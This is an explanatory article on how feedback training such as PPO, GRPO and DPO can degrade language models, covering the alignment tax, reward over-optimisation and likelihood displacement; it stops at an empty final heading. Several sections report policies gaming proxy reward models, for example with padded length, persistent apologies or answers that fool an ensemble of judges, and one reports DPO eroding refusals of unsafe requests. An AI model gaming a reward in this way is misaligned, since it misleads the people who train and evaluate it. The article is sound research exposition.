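# How feedback training can lower a language model's performance inside and outside its training distribution

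## Feedback training and what counts as a loss of performance

Feedback training is the further training of a language model on judgements of its answers, such as preferences between two answers, numerical rewards, written critiques or the verdicts of an automatic checker. It follows pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers usually want feedback training to make the model more helpful, safer or more accurate, and it often does. But it can also lower performance, sometimes on tasks far from the training data and sometimes on new examples from the same source. Whether an experiment shows such a loss depends on where the test examples come from, how many there are, what is scored and which model serves as the baseline.

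### From example answers to rewards

Most recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of the United States, with the expert answer "Washington, DC". Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of that answer. Expert answers are expensive, and preferences typically cost less to collect. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In the tutorial's example, the prompt comes from a student with a late assignment. The preferred answer is a polite draft email to the professor with a new date, and the rejected one is a dismissive reply about having been busy.

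A reward model turns such pairs into a score. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice:

P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a reward of 3 can be interpreted only by comparing it with another answer's reward.

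The next step changes the language model itself. Researchers call the model in training the policy, written π, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The usual aim is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, a fixed starting model and usually the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. For one prompt it is the average, over answers that the policy produces, of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model made rare. The number β sets the price of that movement. If the policy could take any shape at all, the best one would be

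π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose one answer scores one point higher than another. Under this formula, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of the higher-scoring answer against the other by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. With a small β, the reward can therefore outweigh nearly everything in the starting model. This is risky because the reward model only approximates human judgement, so answers can get worse while their scores keep rising.

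Three algorithms recur in this literature. The first, PPO (proximal policy optimization), samples answers from the current policy and scores them with the reward model. A separate value network estimates the expected score, and PPO makes answers more likely if they score above that estimate and less likely if they score below it. PPO also clips its objective, so moving a token's probability outside a narrow band around its previous value brings no further gain.

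GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the value network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the answers with reward 1 get +1 and those with reward 0 get −1. The rewards come from a reward model or, in mathematics and programming, from a check of the final result.

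DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on stored preference pairs, without a reward model or newly generated answers. It widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, measuring each against the reference model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that DPO takes less compute than PPO, which is slow because it must generate answers throughout training, but that learning only from a fixed dataset may limit what DPO explores.

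### Four different tests

InstructGPT, a family of models OpenAI built from its pretrained model GPT-3, illustrates how the tests differ. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used all the steps above except GRPO and DPO. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs, mostly for prompts customers had submitted to OpenAI, and the researchers then trained the policy with PPO.

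A score on seen training items, the examples the model trained on, measures how well the model fits them, not how well it generalises. Ouyang and colleagues saw this difference when they trained their reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gave up to 36 pairs per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each answer appeared in as many as eight pairs. Keeping all the pairs for a prompt in one batch stopped the overfitting and much improved accuracy on validation data.

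An in-distribution evaluation, which statisticians also call i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), tests a model on new items from the same source as its training data. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by user, so the test set contained only prompts from customers absent from the training set. This is somewhat stricter than a random split of prompts, which could put near-identical prompts from one customer in both sets. The test prompts still came through the same service and covered the same kinds of work.

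An out-of-distribution evaluation uses examples from a different source than the training data. Prompt shift occurs when the prompts differ, as when a model trained on customer requests is tested on a public reading-comprehension benchmark. In response shift, the prompts are familiar but the answers differ, which matters most for models that judge answers. For example, the InstructGPT reward model learned mainly from comparisons between outputs of SFT models, but PPO used it to score outputs of a policy that was moving away from those models with every update. High accuracy on held-out comparisons of the SFT models' outputs does not guarantee that the reward model ranks the policy's outputs correctly.

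The people judging a model's outputs can also change. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on data from four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the preferences of contractors who had supplied training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy. The decline was modest, but both groups had passed through the same hiring process.

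### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

Feedback training clearly improved the model's output on prompts from new customers. Contractors preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, 85% of the time over that of GPT-3 of the same size, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

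Performance fell on several public benchmarks: SQuADv2 and DROP, which test whether a model can answer questions about a passage of text; HellaSwag, which tests whether it can pick the most sensible continuation of a short description; and translation from French into English. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt includes a few worked examples. F1 measures overlap with the correct answer, and BLEU measures similarity to a human translation. Higher is better for all scores.

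| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, meaning a loss of other abilities that comes with making a model follow its users' intentions. They worried partly because a large loss would give developers a reason to prefer models that are more capable but less aligned. OpenAI explained that aligning a model only on customer tasks can make it worse at some academic ones. However, PPO raised the score on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 61.4% to 71.1%, and it did not change the score on a test of sentiment classification.

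To reduce these losses, the researchers also trained the policy on ordinary pretraining text during PPO, adding a term to the objective that rewards the model for assigning that text a high probability. They used eight pretraining examples for every answer sampled in reinforcement learning and added the two gradients together, with a large weight on the pretraining part. As the last column of the table shows, this mixture removes the whole loss on SQuADv2, raises the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, and recovers about three quarters of the loss on DROP and on translation. It helped less when the prompt contained no worked examples, where DROP fell from 27.5 to 13.1 under PPO and recovered only to 15.2 with the mixture. Contractors liked the models about equally with and without the mixture, and Ouyang and colleagues named the version with it InstructGPT.

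Strengthening the KL penalty did not restore performance as well as adding pretraining data did. Even with β raised to 2.0, a hundred times its default value, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and its reward dropped sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on customer prompts, so it does little to constrain the policy on other kinds of text, which the pretraining data covers.

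Researchers have continued to use the idea of an alignment tax since GPT-3. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the tax as a usual consequence of this kind of training and gives factual recall and creativity as examples of abilities that suffer. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, treat it as a form of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. They measure the loss as the fall in the model's average score over benchmarks of general ability. They compare this loss with the gain in preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

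In experiments with DPO, Kim and colleagues found that the loss of general ability depended on the training data. They sorted preference pairs by how strongly the reference model already favoured one of the two answers. Training on the pairs with the weakest preference lowered general ability by 0.08 points, while training on a group with a stronger preference lowered it by 0.84 points. Preference accuracy rose by 3.33 points in both cases. A developer can therefore reduce the loss by choosing which pairs to train on.

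The training method also affects how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with SFT in some runs and GRPO in others. They scored each run on held-out items from the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with GRPO kept their older abilities almost intact, while the SFT models lost a good deal. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task's prompts, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy problem with images of digits and 71% in the language models. In the toy problem, the researchers could also work out which correct labels would keep this divergence smallest, and models trained on those labels with SFT forgot even less than models trained with reinforcement learning.

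*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports more forgetting under SFT than under reinforcement learning, but the cause is less settled. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement learning retained more of its earlier ability than the SFT model, even though its KL divergence from the starting model was larger. Distance from the starting model may be a good warning sign of forgetting in many settings without being the cause in all of them.

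### The baseline and the thing scored

Whether a score counts as a loss depends on the baseline. In the InstructGPT table, the French translation score of 36.76 is about three points lower than GPT-3's but almost two points higher than the SFT model's. Even the gap between the SFT and PPO columns doesn't exactly measure the effect of PPO, because the PPO policies started from models that had only two passes over the data in SFT, while the SFT models in the table had sixteen.

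The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on new posts from the same collection. They measured the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's summary to the dataset's reference summary. The base model won 44.97% of the time, the SFT model 59.57%, and the model trained with PPO after SFT 44.30%. PPO therefore lowered the in-distribution win rate by about 15 percentage points relative to the SFT model, but by less than one point relative to the base model. With GRPO instead of PPO, the win rate was 62.57%, so the drop came from this use of PPO and not from reinforcement learning in general.

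An older experiment by Ivison and colleagues shows that whether a score counts as a loss depends on the baseline, and that a training run is hard to sum up in one number. They trained a 13-billion-parameter SFT model with DPO on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots. Instruction following improved from 44.2 to 50.7. The safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1 but stayed well above the Llama 2 base model's 32.7. With a different preference dataset, Nectar, truthfulness rose by more than 11 points and coding fell by about two. The average over all categories went up, so it didn't show the loss in coding.

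Studies report several kinds of score, and one can improve while another worsens. Judged quality is a person's or a judge model's opinion of an answer. Accuracy counts correct results. Answer probability is the chance the model assigns to a stored answer, whether or not it would write that answer itself. The preference accuracy that Kim and colleagues report belongs to this last kind, since the model generates nothing during the test. During InstructGPT's SFT stage, the model's loss on held-out example answers began to worsen after one pass over the data, meaning that it gave those answers less probability than before. Ouyang and colleagues still trained for sixteen passes, because further training improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

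The diversity of a model's answers is another, separate aspect of performance. Karouzos and colleagues measure it by sampling 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and checking them for repeated wording, similar meaning and logical contradiction. A model can win more comparisons while its 16 answers to a prompt become nearly identical. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) applies the older term "alignment tax" to this loss of diversity in aligned models, and connects it with the problem of estimating how uncertain a model is.

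### How large a difference has to be

Even with the baseline and the score fixed, a small drop may be an accident of which prompts landed in the test. Suppose a model wins on 60% of 1,000 prompts. If the prompts are an independent random sample, the standard error of that rate is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0155

or about 1.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 57% to 63%. Now take a second model with a similar win rate on its own independent sample of 1,000 prompts. The errors of the two rates combine, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 2.2 points. The rates must differ by 1.96 times that, about 4.3 points, before the difference is distinguishable from zero at the 95% level.

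By this standard, the 15-point difference between SFT and PPO in the Reddit experiment is far outside sampling error for a test of that size. But detecting the 0.67-point difference between PPO and the base model would require two independent samples of about 42,000 prompts each. Ties can raise the number of prompts needed, because Karouzos and colleagues compute the win rate as wins divided by wins plus losses, which excludes any prompt without a winner.

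Researchers can measure the difference between two models more precisely by testing both on the same prompts and comparing their scores prompt by prompt. Some prompts are easy for every model and some are hard for every model. If the models are tested on separate samples, one may happen to get more easy prompts, which adds noise to the difference. On a shared set, extra easy prompts affect both models alike, so their effect largely cancels. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, and shared prompts usually reduce it by making the covariance positive.

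Suppose two models win on 600 and 570 of the same 1,000 prompts. If we treat the results as independent samples, the three-point gap falls short of the required 4.3 points. But suppose the models have the same outcome on 870 prompts, and of the remaining 130, the better model alone wins 80 and the other alone wins 50. The standard error of the difference is then √(130 − 30²/1,000) / 1,000, or about 1.1 points, and the gap is more than two and a half times that. If the models had instead disagreed on 400 prompts, the standard error would be 2.0 points, and the same gap would be too small to rule out chance. How much pairing helps therefore depends on how often the models succeed and fail together, which can't be calculated from the two win rates alone. These calculations also leave out random variation in training. A second run on the same data with another random seed can produce a better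 or worse model, and measuring that variation requires repeated runs.

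## Optimising a learned reward until answers get worse

Reward over-optimisation is the stage of training at which a learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To find out when the decline begins, researchers need trustworthy judgements at many points in training, and collecting that many from humans is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges.

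### A model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, as the truth. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy that had already undergone SFT generated pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons. The researchers kept 10% for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised the policy against a proxy and used the gold model only to measure the result. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of one.

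They optimised with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which samples n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged but still moves the distribution of answers away from the starting policy, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. That is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the average gold score rose and then fell. Scores on individual prompts were more erratic. Gao and colleagues used a 12-million-parameter proxy to select answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000,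 it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model gave the pothole a higher score than the sponge, which few people would do, because the gold score is also a stand-in for human judgement.

### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

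reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Here, β measures how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain, and is unrelated to the β that weights the KL penalty in the training objective.

The peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero at

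d = e^(α/β − 1)

Substituting this value into the curve gives a peak height of β × e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero at a distance of e^(α/β) from the start, about 2.7 times the distance to the peak.

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.79, where d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20. The score falls to 0.79 at a KL divergence of 100, and near 148 the policy is no better than when it started. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. If β drops from 0.4 to 0.35, the KL divergence at the peak doubles to 41, and the peak score rises by a quarter to 2.24.

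Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula still predicted the gold scores well. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to that point. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Larger proxies could be optimised further before the decline began. In reinforcement learning, the same value of α fit all proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data made almost no difference. The average validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, compared with 0.655 after one pass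 over 8,000 different comparisons.

Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from better answers. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods, because PPO moves the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n does for a similar improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak.

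### Familiar prompts, unfamiliar answers

Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer whose proxy score is two points above average then has an expected gold score one point above average. Half the apparent improvement comes from noise, but choosing answers with higher proxy scores still raises the gold score on average.

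The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors change as the answers change. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in those comparisons, and the proxy keeps rewarding extra length after it has stopped being useful. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing an apology. The policy apologised persistently, and the training run collapsed.

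This can happen even when the prompts stay the same. Gao and colleagues trained the proxy on answers from the starting policy, and optimisation then produced different answers to the same kind of prompt. At a KL divergence of 20, the peak in the worked example, a typical answer is about e^20, or nearly 500 million, times as probable under the trained policy as under the starting one. For an answer of 100 tokens, this requires an average increase of only about 22% in the probability of each token. These small increases can together produce a kind of answer that the starting policy would rarely write and that the proxy's 90,000 training comparisons would hardly cover.

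As with InstructGPT's reward model, a good validation score on the starting policy's answers doesn't rule this out. If developers test the policy on new prompts from the training source, they will measure a performance loss on in-distribution prompts that comes from a shift in the policy's responses. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to account for most of β, and they interpret the lower β of larger proxies as greater robustness to unfamiliar answers. They base this on the curves and ran no separate experiment to isolate the cause.

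Their design also leaves out any mismatch between the gold model and people, which can be large. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), a gold model based on Llama-3.1-8B had a validation accuracy of 75.2% on preference data, so it disagreed with about a quarter of the recorded choices. A falling gold score is good evidence that the policy is exploiting the proxy, but a rising score is weaker evidence that people would prefer the answers.

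### The same pattern without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model, yet it shows the same rise and fall in answer quality. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. All three train on the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. DPO's loss keeps falling as this gap widens, SLiC's stops falling once the gap reaches a set size, and IPO's rises again if the gap overshoots its target.

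Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. For each method and model size they tried seven values of β, which again sets how strongly training penalises KL divergence. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

The win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models with a wide KL budget did best within the first quarter of a single pass over the data, and further training made them worse. They had not yet seen any pair twice, so this was not ordinary overfitting through repetition. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference model and began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO was the method most resistant to over-optimisation, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline.

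The study plots the declines as curves and doesn't state their size in points. With 256 posts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about three points, so a drop of a few points between two checkpoints could be chance. The overall evidence is stronger than any one such comparison because the pattern recurs across methods and model sizes, and also appears with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The data therefore support a rise followed by a fall, but don't establish which formula describes it best.

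This happens because preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers to one prompt, A, B and C. The dataset contains one comparison in which A beat B and another in which B beat A, and C never appears. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the policy does the same. A policy that gives A and B 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and C 98%, even though the second policy nearly always produces an answer that nobody has judged.

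They then trained a small network on a simulated task with a single preference pair. All three methods moved a substantial share of probability to sequences outside the training data. DPO can even lower the probability of the preferred answer, which leaves more probability for unseen answers. A response shift can therefore occur even when the policy generates nothing during training.

The usual training statistics don't reveal the problem. For DPO and SLiC, a model's win rate had little or no correlation with its loss or with how accurately it ranked preference pairs. Penalising length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the win rate still declined at high KL divergence.

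### Which remedies have held up

Early stopping and more preference data are the best-supported ways to limit over-optimisation, although neither makes it safe to optimise a reward model indefinitely. Ensembles of reward models also reduce over-optimisation but don't prevent it. Fresh labels address the cause of over-optimisation more directly, but researchers have tested them less.

Early stopping works if the developer can tell when answer quality peaks. The proxy score keeps rising past that point, so the developer has to generate answers at several checkpoints and get a more trustworthy judgement of them. A KL penalty can partly substitute for early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that the two had the same effect on the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, but they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

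A KL limit that is safe for one model may be too high for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports runs with an objective that drops the reference model and rewards varied answers instead. Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters did not collapse immediately as their KL divergence steadily grew, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely over-optimised at similar KL values. Training with a well-tuned KL penalty remained stable, though this stability depended on the size of the penalty.

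The amount of preference data also affects how far a policy can safely move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

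This growth is very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but √(log M) by only 1.4. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The trend persisted when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the possible gain is at most proportional to the square root of either the KL budget or a term that grows like log M, whichever is smaller. The budget should therefore grow with log M, or by about 0.7 for each doubling of the data. The theorem only limits the gain, so it explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. The proof assumes that the proxy equals the expected gold reward given the data, and raising the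 average of such a proxy can't lower the average gold reward. The average gold reward can fall only if the proxy overrates some of the answers that optimisation favours. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they don't show whether the law holds when researchers train the policy itself or use human labels.

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. An early experiment by Coste and colleagues, with synthetic labels, suggested that this worked well. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used preferences from human annotators and found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models, but that language models could still gain reward in several ways without improving their answers. If all the reward models start from the same pretrained model, their disagreement reflects the limited number of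 preference pairs and may not reveal errors that they share from pretraining. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several designs that need less compute, including reward models that share most of their network and a single reward model made by averaging the parameters of several.

A more recent test supports the cautious view. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used an ensemble of language models, instead of known correct answers, to judge a policy's solutions to mathematics problems. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, improved at first. With further training, the ensemble's reward continued to rise while accuracy fell, as had happened with a single judge. The ensemble made the reward smoother, but the policy had learned to produce answers that all the judges scored highly.

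Fresh labels bring the reward model's training data closer to the policy's current answers. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is β × d × log k higher than with a single round. With the illustrative values used earlier, dividing the distance to the peak into two rounds adds 1.24 to the score, and a third round adds another 0.73. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Under these assumptions, the gain grows without limit as k increases, so the estimate must fail at some point.

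The estimate broadly agrees with Wolf and colleagues' findings from repeatedly training reward models on updated feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the updates slowed over-optimisation, but each round brought a smaller gain than the last.

Reusing old labels is cheaper, but the evidence for it is weak. In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) periodically retrained a reward model on up to 2,000 existing preference pairs that resembled the policy's current answers. They tested four ways of choosing the pairs, using GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters). After two rounds, the four resulting policies won 53% to 59% of comparisons with a policy whose reward model was trained on 2,000 pairs not selected this way. Against a policy whose reward model was trained on 75,000 pairs, two of the four won 55%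 and the other two won 41%. Two rounds are too few to show whether the method would delay a later decline.

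## When DPO makes the preferred answer less likely

The form of DPO's loss shows how the preferred answer can become less likely during training. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × m), where m = log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]

The loss depends on the policy only through m, the margin between the two answers. The margin grows if the preferred answer becomes more likely, but it also grows if both answers become less likely and the rejected one falls further.

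Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt, and nobody has judged the third. The table compares the reference model with two policies that DPO could produce at β = 0.1.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Third | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.603 |
| Policy B | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.603 |

Under policy A, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 0.405 and the rejected answer's by 2.303. The margin is therefore 1.897, and the loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.603 even though the preferred answer loses a third of its probability. Policy B has the same loss because it also makes the preferred answer ten times as likely as the rejected one. If the third answer is harmful, policy A gives a harmful answer 78% of the time.

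PPO would sample the third answer often and adjust its probability according to the reward model's score, which may be wrong, whereas DPO has no score for that answer.

Researchers have often seen both probabilities fall in practice. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it.

### Why similar answers cause trouble

The loss allows this fall but doesn't cause it by itself. If every answer had its own adjustable score, a small gradient step would raise the preferred answer's score, lower the rejected answer's by the same amount and leave the third unchanged, so the preferred answer's probability would always rise. But a language model computes all its answers with shared parameters, so changing one answer's score also changes others.

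In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when training reduces the loss but the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls. They call displacement benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or tokens, or the SFT stage. To test whether it needs several examples or long answers, Razin and colleagues trained models on one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement.

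Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No", "Never" and "Maybe" gained. These figures are the largest falls during training, measured on the training prompt and averaged over ten runs with different prompts. They show that displacement can happen in a very simple setting, but they don't measure generalisation. Displacement also occurred without the SFT stage and with IPO in place of DPO.

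DPO can make the preferred answer less likely because of how the model represents words. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying that token's vector with a vector for the text so far, called the hidden embedding. To increase the margin, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens share a meaning, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors have in common.

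In an invented example, each answer has a vector whose first number stands for negation and whose second stands for some other property. "No" is (1, 2), "Never" is (1, 3) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0, −1). The first number is zero because both answers are equally negative. A step of length one in that direction changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −2, −3 and −1. If their probabilities were 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, they become 0.41, 0.03 and 0.56. The ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen, as intended, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

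For longer answers, the hidden embeddings also matter. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and call the sum H⁺ here. With H⁻ as the corresponding sum for the rejected answer, their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

where the dot denotes the inner product of two vectors. A higher score means that the model represents the answers as more similar. The formula comes from a simplified theory that treats hidden embeddings as freely trainable, so the researchers checked it on ordinary preference data. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs taken from five points in the ranking by CHES. The higher the group's score, the more log-probability its preferred answers lost, while in the groups with low scores the preferred answers gained. Neither the number of edits that separate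 the two texts nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

### A model trained to refuse that refuses less

Razin and colleagues also found that displacement can undo safety training. They took unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse them, and had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to every request. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were always preferred. If both answers had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on 85% of its own pairs and held out the rest.

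On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The paper reports similar drops on held-out prompts, so performance also fell on unseen prompts from the training distribution. The training data contained nothing meant to make the models more willing to comply, so a deliberate trade of safety for helpfulness can't explain the drops.

For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, because the models had already had safety training. Such a pair gives no information about whether to refuse, and training on it makes one refusal less likely in order to favour the other. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered refusal rates, as training on the full dataset had. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also lowered them.

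Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusal rates by filtering the data. They kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for answer length, and DPO on those pairs raised refusal rates. Training on so few pairs could explain a smaller drop, but not an increase. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, while keeping more brought the drop back. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. The pairs with low scores tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal, so in this case a developer might get much of the benefit by discarding pairs whose answers were both refusals or both non-refusals.

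Filtering this heavily may waste useful data in other settings. Razin and colleagues themselves suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has improved many models. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs and uses a curriculum, in which the difficulty of each pair guides how training uses it. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, a large set of general preference pairs, this method outperformed two modified DPO losses designed to prevent displacement.

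### Where the answers in a pair come from

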